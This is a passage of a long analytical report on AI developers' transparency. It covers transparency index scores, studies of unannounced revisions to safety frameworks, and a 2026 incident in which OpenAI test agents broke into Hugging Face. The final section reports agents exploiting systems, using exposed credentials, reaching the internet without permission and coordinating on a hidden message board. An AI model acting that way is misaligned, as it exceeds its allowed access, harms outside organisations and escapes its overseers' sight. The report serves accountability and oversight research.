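Five large developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, placed in the middle of the ranking, between fourth and ninth. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. They knew of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose much the same things, but Anthropic discloses more. OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic did not, for its rewards to people who report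 flaws and for its policy on deleting users' data.

Companies that let anyone download their models' weights averaged 50, and the others averaged about 35. But Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all release weights and scored 32 or less, so the higher average depends heavily on IBM and AI21 Labs.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a project web page from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30%. Ten of the 23 companies are missing from the results. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company told the team that it was too busy to write a report, and another that it did not regard itself as an AI developer.

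### What companies publish, subject by subject

The table gives the average score of all 13 companies on each of the larger subjects, then the points earned by five developers of frontier models. It leaves out four small subjects, which account for 11 of the 100 indicators.

| Subject (number of indicators) | Average, all 13 | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
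| Where training data came from (12) | 31% | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Size and make-up of training data (5) | 15% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing power, energy, emissions (9) | 26% | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Basic facts about the model (4) | 38% | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Access for outsiders (4) | 40% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Capabilities (4) | 40% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Risks (5) | 32% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
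| Safeguards in the model (5) | 37% | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Release (8) | 69% | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Usage data (5) | 25% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Impact (7) | 29% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 43% | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Rules for the model's behaviour (4) | 67% | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rules for users (5) | 69% | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Safeguards for business customers (5) | 75% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

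**Training data.** Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on the indicators that cover the size of their training data, its languages and types of source, whether outsiders can inspect it, and whether someone else could reassemble it. Only IBM named the sources of the data it licenses, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Copyright lawsuits give companies one reason to disclose little about their data.

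**Computing power.** Nine companies disclosed who ran the computers they trained on, in many cases themselves. Only IBM and Writer stated how much computing power the final training run took. Wan and colleagues point out that the developers whose models probably used the most computing power, according to estimates from the research group Epoch, are the most secretive. An outsider therefore can't tell from most companies' own documents whether a model has passed the computing thresholds in California's and Europe's laws. IBM and Writer were also the only companies to give the total cost of their models, which Writer put at between $7 million and $8 million.

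Ten companies disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental cost of training. Meta was the only American technology giant to disclose any. It reported that training Llama 4 emitted the equivalent of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide, based on the power grids it used, or zero after counting the clean energy it had matched against its electricity use.

**The model and who gets access to it.** Six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models. To earn a single point, a company has to disclose all of the following: the kinds of input and output, the size, the components and the architecture. Five companies released their model's weights. Only Amazon and IBM said how many outsiders had special access, such as early access for testing.

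**Evaluations.** Every company except Midjourney published tests of what its model can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company reported train-test overlap, the amount of test material that was also in the training data. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the skill, so this omission makes all the published capability scores harder to trust.

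Companies publish less about model risks than about model capabilities. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and an outsider could repeat only IBM's tests. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their safeguards worked. Google, Meta and xAI did not name the outside parties they contracted to evaluate risk. Wan and colleagues think commercial incentives explain much of this, because good capability scores help sell a model, while published risks could help someone sue the developer.

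**Usage and impact.** All 13 companies published terms of use and a list of what users may and may not do. None gave detailed figures on how much its model is used, and most published little about who the users are or how the model has affected them. Anthropic did better than the other frontier developers on usage, partly because it has published analyses of what people ask Claude to do, one of them based on a million conversations.

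The scoring rules allow credit on usage data for admitting that information is missing, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the public knows how people use a model. Writer earned all five points and IBM four, but both sell models to businesses that run the models themselves, and both said they lacked key information about how those customers use them.

### How OpenAI's o3 scored 35

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows how these rules work in practice. It covers o3, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. For each indicator, it lists what the company said, the score, and the researchers' reason for the score.

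OpenAI earned one of the 34 upstream points, for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and telling website owners how to block it. Its entry for 28 of the 34 indicators is "Not disclosed". To explain how it acquired its training data, OpenAI repeated a sentence from the o3 system card, which mentions public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. The researchers refused the point because the exact methods remained unclear. They also refused points for the card's statement that OpenAI uses "rigorous filtering", because it did not describe all the steps.

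OpenAI did better on the model itself, with 13 of 30 points. It earned one for publishing the results of capability tests, including a score of 71% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It lost the point for repeatable tests because its released code did not cover all of them. It earned two more for listing the risks it considered and testing for them, and three for describing its safeguards, matching them to risks and comparing the model with and without them. Another five came from disclosing its release stages, the risk thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for retiring old versions, a change log and its terms of use. All 13 companies earned the points for the change log and terms of use.

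Scoring varies in strictness. OpenAI offers outside researchers up to $1,000 of free use of its models and reviews applications every three months. The index team gave no point for this because OpenAI had not published its criteria for choosing researchers or a deadline for telling applicants the result.

The researchers scored one passage in OpenAI's report on three indicators. In it, OpenAI described giving early access to outside evaluators and to the American and British government institutes. The researchers gave no point for special access, because OpenAI did not say how many organisations had received it, and none for evaluation before release, because OpenAI left out the terms of the work and any payments. They gave a point for disclosing who had evaluated the model's risks, although the standard for that indicator also asks for numbers covering all the parties involved. A stricter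 scorer might have refused that point. One point would not change the overall picture, but differences of two or three points between companies probably mean little.

The other 21 points covered downstream disclosures. OpenAI earned all five points for the safeguards it offers to business customers and five of seven for monitoring after release, but only one of seven for impact.

The researchers award points for what companies state and do not check whether the statements are true. OpenAI earned a point for protecting its model's weights from theft by linking to a blog post that described measures for secure infrastructure, but the researchers did not inspect OpenAI's security. A point also does not always indicate good conduct. Under the written standards, a company that admitted doing nothing to reduce risk in post-training (the later stage of training, when developers shape a model's behaviour)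 could earn up to four points that OpenAI earned by describing and testing its safeguards.

### The rise in 2024 and the fall in 2025

Over two years, the index's average score rose from 37 to 58 and then fell to about 41, partly because companies changed what they disclosed and partly because the index changed.

In 2023 the researchers collected public information on ten companies themselves. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write their own reports, and 14 did. The companies disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise. About half the points scored by AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha came from new information. Several companies revealed how much computing power they had used, or stated that they did not use human labour to create training data.

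In 2023, then, companies had not published some information that they were willing to give to anyone who asked carefully enough. The 2024 score therefore partly measured the effect of the index itself. A company that stopped taking part could lose points without withdrawing anything it had published elsewhere.

In 2025 the team kept nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, derived 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. Many of the revised standards are harder to meet. For instance, a company could previously earn a point by saying that its language model was capable of "text generation", while the new indicator requires a list of the abilities the company trained for. Other changes made points easier to get, such as requiring only the five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

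The list of companies changed too. Nine companies appear in both editions. The five that dropped out after 2024 had averaged somewhere in the sixties, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. Replacing one group with the other would have lowered the average even if no company had changed its behaviour.

The average score of the nine companies graded in both 2024 and 2025 fell by five or six points, from about 55 to 49, compared with a 17-point fall in the average for all companies graded each year. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Writer's rose by 16 and IBM's by 31. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024, but the researchers had to write them in 2025. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average fell by less than two points, although five companies' scores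 went down.

Most of the headline fall therefore came from the change in companies. The stricter indicators probably account for some of the rest, but by how much is unknown, because nobody has rescored the 2025 disclosures under the 2024 rules. Still, there is good evidence that some companies now publish less, because Wan and colleagues compared what they had written on the same topics in both years:

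- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions in 2024. It gave none of these for its 2025 model.
- Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 and none for Llama 4.
- OpenAI's GPT-4 system card explained how staff and automated systems catch people who break its usage rules. The o3 card has much less on this.

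Mistral is harder to judge. Its 2024 model had open weights and its 2025 model did not, and it lost all 15 of its upstream points. Some of that loss reflects a real change in what it releases. But the researchers wrote its 2025 report, and reports they wrote scored about half as much on average as reports that companies wrote. The researchers are unlikely to find some facts, such as how a company divides its staff between teams, unless the company provides them.

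Wan and colleagues tried to separate unwillingness to disclose from lack of participation. They picked six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as model weights or a change log, so writing a report could not help. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points on these indicators, and companies that did not averaged 3.5. The gap is smaller but remains, which suggests that the companies without reports tend to be more secretive.

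The 2025 scores also predate most of the laws that might raise them. The team finished before SB 53 took effect and before the European Commission could issue fines. Wan and colleagues expected the EU's required summaries of training content to increase scores in 2026, and wrote the data indicators to match the EU's template. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, is the journal version of the 2025 edition. The scores describe Claude 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3, all of which their developers have since replaced. They cover only released flagship models, not those kept for internal use.

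### The AI Transparency Atlas

Mamirov and colleagues, who counted section names and found that model documents have little in common, also sorted the contents of 100 model cards from Hugging Face into 11 categories. They rated each category in each card as detailed, merely mentioned or absent.

More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation scores and computing requirements. About 65% had something on safety evaluation, about 60% on bias and fairness, and about 60% on unsuitable uses. Only about 20% covered interpretability, or how far people can explain the model's outputs from its inner workings. A caption in the paper describes safety-critical categories as often falling below 50%, but of these figures only the one for interpretability does. The depth of the entries is better evidence of a gap, because many cards mention safety, bias and limitations but few describe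 them in any detail.

As with the section names, most of this sample comes from outside the frontier companies, so the figures show the practices of the wider field.

The paper has a separate scorecard for larger models, covering 50 models from many providers. It gives safety tests and critical risks 45% of the total weight, and hardware, software and energy use together 5%. A program searches the web for documents on each topic, and three language models vote on whether the information is detailed, mentioned or absent. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. Deception was the worst-documented topic. The models lost 148 of a possible 200 points on it, compared with 124 on hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and 116 on child safety.

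xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each score about 80% on this scorecard. In the same month, xAI scored 14 out of 100 on the index, which Microsoft had declined to take part in. Much of the gap is because the two measure different things. More than a third of the index's points are for data, computing power, staffing and cost, about which xAI discloses almost nothing. Mamirov and colleagues count mostly safety topics, on which a developer can score well with one thorough system card. xAI may also have improved, since the index scored Grok 3 and Mamirov and colleagues wrote after the release of Grok 4.1, whose documents concentrate on refusals, attacks and dangerous uses.

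The automated method probably inflates scores as well. The index team found that its AI agent returned passages that only looked relevant, and that spotting them often took expertise. Three language models voting on the same search results could easily all mistake such passages for relevant ones. Where the two studies disagree, the index's scores have better support, since two people checked each score and the company had a chance to reply.

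Neither team asked members of the public, journalists or legislators to find an answer in the documents it scored. A developer can therefore earn full marks on a topic with a passage that only specialists can follow.

### Gemini 2.5 and late publication

Google also published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 late, and the delay drew scrutiny from British lawmakers, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Google's score of 41 in the index was for Gemini 2.5.

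The scoring captures only a little of this. Two of the 100 indicators depend on timing, one for publishing capability tests at release and the other for publishing risk tests at release. Google earned the first point but not the second. Wan and colleagues do not explain that decision in their paper, so it isn't clear whether the late documents were the reason. For most other indicators, a fact Google published weeks after release would count the same as one published that day, because the researchers scored the companies in July and August and accepted corrections afterward.

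The delay matters most to people who need the information early, such as a business choosing a model in the first weeks after its release or a legislator preparing to question the company. In California, SB 53 now requires frontier developers to publish some of this information in transparency reports by release day.

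## How published safety frameworks change between versions

Scoring studies record what companies had published at one time, but developers keep revising their safety frameworks. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. A reader who knows only an older version may rely on a commitment that the developer has since dropped. Because SB 53 holds large developers to their own frameworks, loosening a framework also reduces the developer's legal obligations.

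*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how many of these changes readers could learn about from the developers' own explanations. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 framework files from the 12 developers covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Five of the developers have published only one version. The other seven have made 19 revisions between them, and Zhu traced 12 of those revisions commitment by commitment.

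### Coding each change

In Zhu's study, a commitment is a statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, in words as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Zhu checked each commitment in the earlier version against the later one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu counted commitments that appeared only in the later version as additions, and found 710 commitments across the 12 revisions.

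A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, the threshold or event that triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, unlike renumbering a paragraph. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is also material, because such a list sets the scope, but dropping an illustration after "for example" is not. When a company tightened a commitment in one respect and loosened it in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

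Zhu then coded a change as announced if someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. For example, Meta stated in its 2026 changelog that its measure for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu coded that change as announced.

A change is partially announced if the developer mentions the affected commitment, or the group it belongs to, without explaining what happened to it. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so every twelve months. Its changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence".

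A change is silent if the developer published an account of its changes that doesn't mention it. In 2023 OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access when it released models. Version 2 of its framework has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the change.

The silent revision rate has two forms:

Strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

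Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu coded 28 as announced, 31 as partially announced and 27 as silent. The strict rate is 67% (58 of 86), which includes the partially announced changes, and the lenient rate is 31%, which includes only the silent ones.

Even the strict standard gives developers some benefit of the doubt. Version 3.0 dropped version 2.2's promise to delete model weights in certain circumstances. Zhu counted this change as announced because Anthropic had explained in general terms that it was loosening its unilateral commitments, although the explanation did not identify the promise about weights as one of them.

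### Four kinds of account

Developers explain their revisions in four ways, if they explain them at all:

- A redline is a marked-up copy of the document that shows every insertion and deletion. Only Anthropic publishes these, for five of its eight revisions.
- An itemised account is a changelog that lists changes one by one. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft each published one for their only revision, as did Google DeepMind for version 3.1 and Anthropic for versions 2.0 and 2.1.
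- A narrative account is prose, usually an announcement post. Google DeepMind used one for versions 2.0 and 3.0, Naver (a South Korean internet company) for its only revision, and Anthropic for version 3.0.
- xAI published no account of any kind for its four revisions.

Zhu counts seven revisions of Anthropic's safety framework in the text, but Zhu's table of versions lists eight, as does the version history on Anthropic's website.

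Companies sometimes replace a published framework without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of which fixed typos or links. The only material changes came when Meta replaced its framework in March 2025. One of them narrowed the scope of the whole document, so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones available. Two people who downloaded "version 1.1" a few weeks apart could therefore have documents with different commitments.

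### Anthropic's policy from version 3.0 to 3.1

Zhu assumes that a redline shows every change, and therefore gives redlined revisions a rate of zero and leaves them out of the 12. To test this assumption, Zhu traced Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to version 3.1, which took effect in April 2026. Of the 61 commitments, Anthropic kept 56, weakened four and added one. The redline marks all five material changes.

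Anthropic also described the revision in prose on its website and in the changelog at the back of the policy. Zhu checked the five changes against only these two descriptions, without the redline. Two of the five then counted as silent under the strict standard (40%) and one under the lenient standard (20%).

One of the two changes involves Risk Reports, the documents in which Anthropic periodically assesses the catastrophic risks of its models. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February, provided that "separate internal reviewers" would give comprehensive feedback on each report. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company promises to "solicit" comprehensive internal feedback and no longer specifies that the reviewers must be separate. The changelog mentions a change in "how we use internal feedback on Risk Reports" but does not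 disclose that the change loosens this safeguard. Zhu coded the change as partially announced.

The other change affects which unreleased models a Risk Report must cover. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to include an internal model if it could pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. Under version 3.1, the comparison is with the models covered in an earlier Risk Report. Once a report has covered one risky internal model, Anthropic may not have to include a second one that is about as risky. The new test could also bring in more models, because a public model released since the last report no longer counts in the comparison. Neither prose description mentions this change.

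On its website, Anthropic called the revision "two minor updates" that did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the changelog, it listed three points and acknowledged that one of them, the new definition of its threshold for automated AI research, involved "some substantive changes". Although the policy requires Anthropic to record differences from the previous draft in the changelog, the change to the scope of Risk Reports is missing. Anyone can find that change in the redline, but the redline has 15 blocks of altered text, six of them purely editorial, and readers have to work out which ones matter and whether they loosen or tighten the policy.

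### How much change developers identify

The table covers the eight revisions for which Zhu could calculate a rate. The xAI revisions have no rate because xAI published nothing to compare them with.

| Revision | Account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
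| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | Itemised | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
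| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Developers clearly identified a little over a third of their material changes. For another third, they named the general area but not the specific change. Google DeepMind, for example, used to define one of its research thresholds as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. In version 3.0 it removed the figure and the dates, and in its announcement it said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

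Itemised accounts had a strict rate of 61%, slightly better than the 70% for narrative ones, but with only eight revisions the gap could easily be chance. Length made little difference. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words. Zhu argues that the number of separate items matters more, since developers who listed more items tended to have lower rates (a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This evidence is also weak, because a long list may reflect a large revision. When Zhu divided the number of items by the number of material changes, the correlation almost disappeared (−0.13).

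### Weakened commitments

Across all 12 revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The share stays between 67% and 78% when Zhu leaves out any one company. It falls to 70% without the changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment.

That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so it doesn't mean that frameworks became 75% weaker. If each new commitment counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up just under half of all material changes. But new and lost commitments aren't necessarily equally important, since a company can add many minor procedures while dropping one important limit.

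One such loss is the limit on lying that xAI set in August 2025. Gallagher reports that xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% on the MASK benchmark, just inside the limit. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a general promise to apply "risk acceptance criteria" to each risk. Zhu found no explanation from xAI for the change, although SB 53 by then required a justification within 30 days. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law.

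Developers were also less open about loosening commitments than about tightening them. On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The same was true of seven of the eight revisions, though the gap was only two percentage points in Anthropic's version 3.0, which had just four strengthenings.

Under the lenient standard the difference nearly disappears, as 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Developers therefore mentioned both at similar rates but were vaguer about the weakenings. The statistical test behind the strict result also treats each change as independent, although changes in one revision share the same authors and announcement. Zhu warns that this kind of test overstates precision when comparing types of account, and the warning applies here too.

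Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. Diane Vaughan argued, in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, that specialisation keeps any one part of an organisation from seeing the whole. The people who write a changelog might likewise describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments. That would explain why accounts are patchy, but not why they cover weakenings less well than strengthenings. The other explanation is that organisations show outsiders a favourable picture that differs from what they do. Zhu prefers it because it would explain this bias, but does not claim that anyone intended to hide anything. The headline numbers overstate the case for it, because the lenient standard produces a near-tie.

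### The reliability of the coding

Zhu held the hypothesis, wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions, and no other person independently coded the changes. A Claude model did the first pass under Zhu's direction. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows one by one and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and changing one. The same model then coded all the rows three more times in fresh runs, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any run differed.

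Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on their direction, but less well on whether the developer had announced them. Agreement on announcements was about 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

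Disagreements of that kind affect the strict rate but not the lenient one. In the sample, the strict rate was 52% and 55% under the two models' codes and 58% under Zhu's. When Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu recoded many changes from silent to partially announced, while the strict rate fell from 67% to 64%. Human coding might change either rate again. All the coding models come from Anthropic, whose two revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes. Anthropic's strict rates are close to the average, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but the study doesn't test for it.

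Some codes are debatable. Zhu treats Anthropic's move from version 1.0 to 2.0 as silently replacing a promise to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". But version 2.2 still included a promise to pause training if a model outgrew its security standard, so the earlier commitment at least partly survived.

The rate also depends on how finely Zhu splits the commitments. If a company rewrites a section and mentions the rewrite in one line, dividing that section into three commitments produces three poorly announced changes instead of one. When Zhu recalculated by section, counting a section as announced if any change in it was announced, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate fell to 20%.

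It is hard to know whether these rates are high because nobody has calculated them for other industries. Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026), a preliminary attempt to classify how internet platforms disclose changes to their terms, may eventually help. Platforms often make these changes with little or no direct notice to users.

### The Midas Project's Watchtower

Zhu names the Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower as the closest earlier effort. The dashboard logs edits that AI companies make to their policy documents, including unannounced ones. Gallagher says it also tracks violations, and that the group has repeatedly seen companies set aside commitments that conflicted with releasing a model.

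In its Watchtower, The Midas Project can describe a case in detail, ask the company about it, and check whether the company kept its promise, which Zhu did not attempt. But the Watchtower has no fixed rule for what counts as a change and no count of the changes that companies announced, so its cases cannot show how common unannounced changes are. The Midas Project also chooses its cases as a campaigner. Zhu's results support its general complaint about unannounced edits, but they also show that companies announced some of the most controversial changes, including Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral pause.

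### Why developers revise their frameworks

One reason developers give for revising their frameworks is that they learn from using them. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and in 2024 it doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It had finished one round three days late, and argued that the short interval led to rushed testing. When it announced version 3.0, the company said it had learned a great deal in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026).

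Competition is another reason frameworks change. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever other companies did. In version 3.1, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the more careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It still promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has a significant lead. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* called the loss of the broader promise a striking change.

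OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, but its new framework allowed it to release a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI included this in its list of changes. Fortune reported that some experts praised the company for publishing the update, while others criticised the policy.

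Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave a less obvious reason for the change. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold would have forced a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. If he is right, a softer rule might make risk assessments more honest, but they would also have fewer consequences. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

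Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI presented the rewrite as part of a wider tightening of its safety standards. OpenAI said in August 2026, after the breach of Hugging Face's systems, that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023.

These are arguments for changing the rules. None of them explains why a company should leave some of the changes out of its changelog.

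### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty" that would legally require developers to list each material change to a commitment, and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. SB 53 requires developers to justify changes to their frameworks, but the justification may not cover every change. The EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog stating how and why a framework changed, but Zhu argues that a general line about "less prescriptive" safeguards would satisfy this requirement.

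There is little sign that the existing duties have helped so far. Of the eight revisions, the three made before SB 53 took effect had a strict rate of 60%, and the five made afterwards had a strict rate of 67%. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, and the companies and kinds of revision also differed between the two groups.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework goes a little further than SB 53 requires by including an itemised changelog covering four versions. But by the time Zhu collected the documents, the three earlier versions were no longer on the host site, so nobody could check the changelog against them. A rule requiring developers to list their changes would probably also need to require them to keep old versions online.

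Zhu says a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, but this doesn't quite fit the proposal, because a redline doesn't indicate whether a commitment has become stronger or weaker. Zhu found that none of Anthropic's texts gave the direction of two of the five changes in version 3.1. For a complete rewrite like version 3.0, a redline would mark almost every line. A list would be more useful there, but the developer would have to decide which changes were material and could leave out any it considered mere clarifications.

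The EU's AI Office could do much of this checking without any new law. It has the updated frameworks of the Code's signatories, so it could calculate their silent revision rates.

Gallagher wants to restrict the changes themselves, because she thinks companies should not write the standards that others judge them by. She points to financial auditing, where an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Under Zhu's proposal, a developer could still weaken any commitment as long as it listed the change.

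## Incident reports and the disclosure of unreleased models

A developer can choose when to announce a change to its safety framework and how to explain it. It has much less control over when and how it discloses an incident, particularly if the victim has already noticed. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI did so after the victim had published its own account, Anthropic after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records, and Meta and Google after journalists had found out.

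### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of the safeguards it puts on released products.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and published the first account. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had got into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it and was still checking whether the breach affected customers or partners. It had told law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens.

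OpenAI also did not connect the breach to its own research systems at first. According to the technical report it published in August, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had exposed its data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in its research systems set off an investigation. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own breach, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. The software developer Simon Willison called this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which reconstructs the events from an OpenAI talk.

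OpenAI (2026) published a statement on 21 July. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model", outlined the attack and called its findings preliminary. Over the next five weeks it added to this account four times:

- On 28 July it explained that the pre-release model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests.
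- On 29 July it announced that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, would examine the models' behaviour.
- On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, its researchers described an improvised message board on which agents had been exchanging information, a practice that began in May.
- On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood published their own 91-page report the same day, according to Fortune (2026).

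A letter from two members of Congress, posted by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), cites two news reports about the incident. Reuters reported on 25 July that OpenAI had failed to notice the hacking for a week, and WIRED published an article about the other services on 28 July, the same day as OpenAI's update. It isn't clear whether WIRED's questions prompted the update.

OpenAI's early accounts left out facts that it probably already had. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to send messages, but neither its statement nor its two July updates mentioned this message board. The public learned of it 16 days later. OpenAI may have had good reasons to wait, since its staff were still working out what the messages meant. But a reader of the July statement would have pictured a few models acting separately, when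 about 1,200 agents had been in contact.

The facts least flattering to OpenAI came out last, when Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to them on the day OpenAI released its technical report. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected server offline. It reported the software flaw to the vendor, JFrog, on 6 July, ten days before the public heard anything, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

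OpenAI's 28 July update said that no models planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. Its technical report adds that on 19 July a different internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, regained administrator access to OpenAI's own package server. OpenAI stressed that this model had gone through different post-training from Astra. The update's statement was accurate but narrow, because this second attack was on OpenAI rather than Hugging Face. A customer waiting for Astra would have had reason to want both pieces of information.

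### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the outside investigation, which OpenAI agreed on 29 July. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

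The investigators had seven questions to answer. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, whether the agents had hidden their actions, and whether they had worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed.

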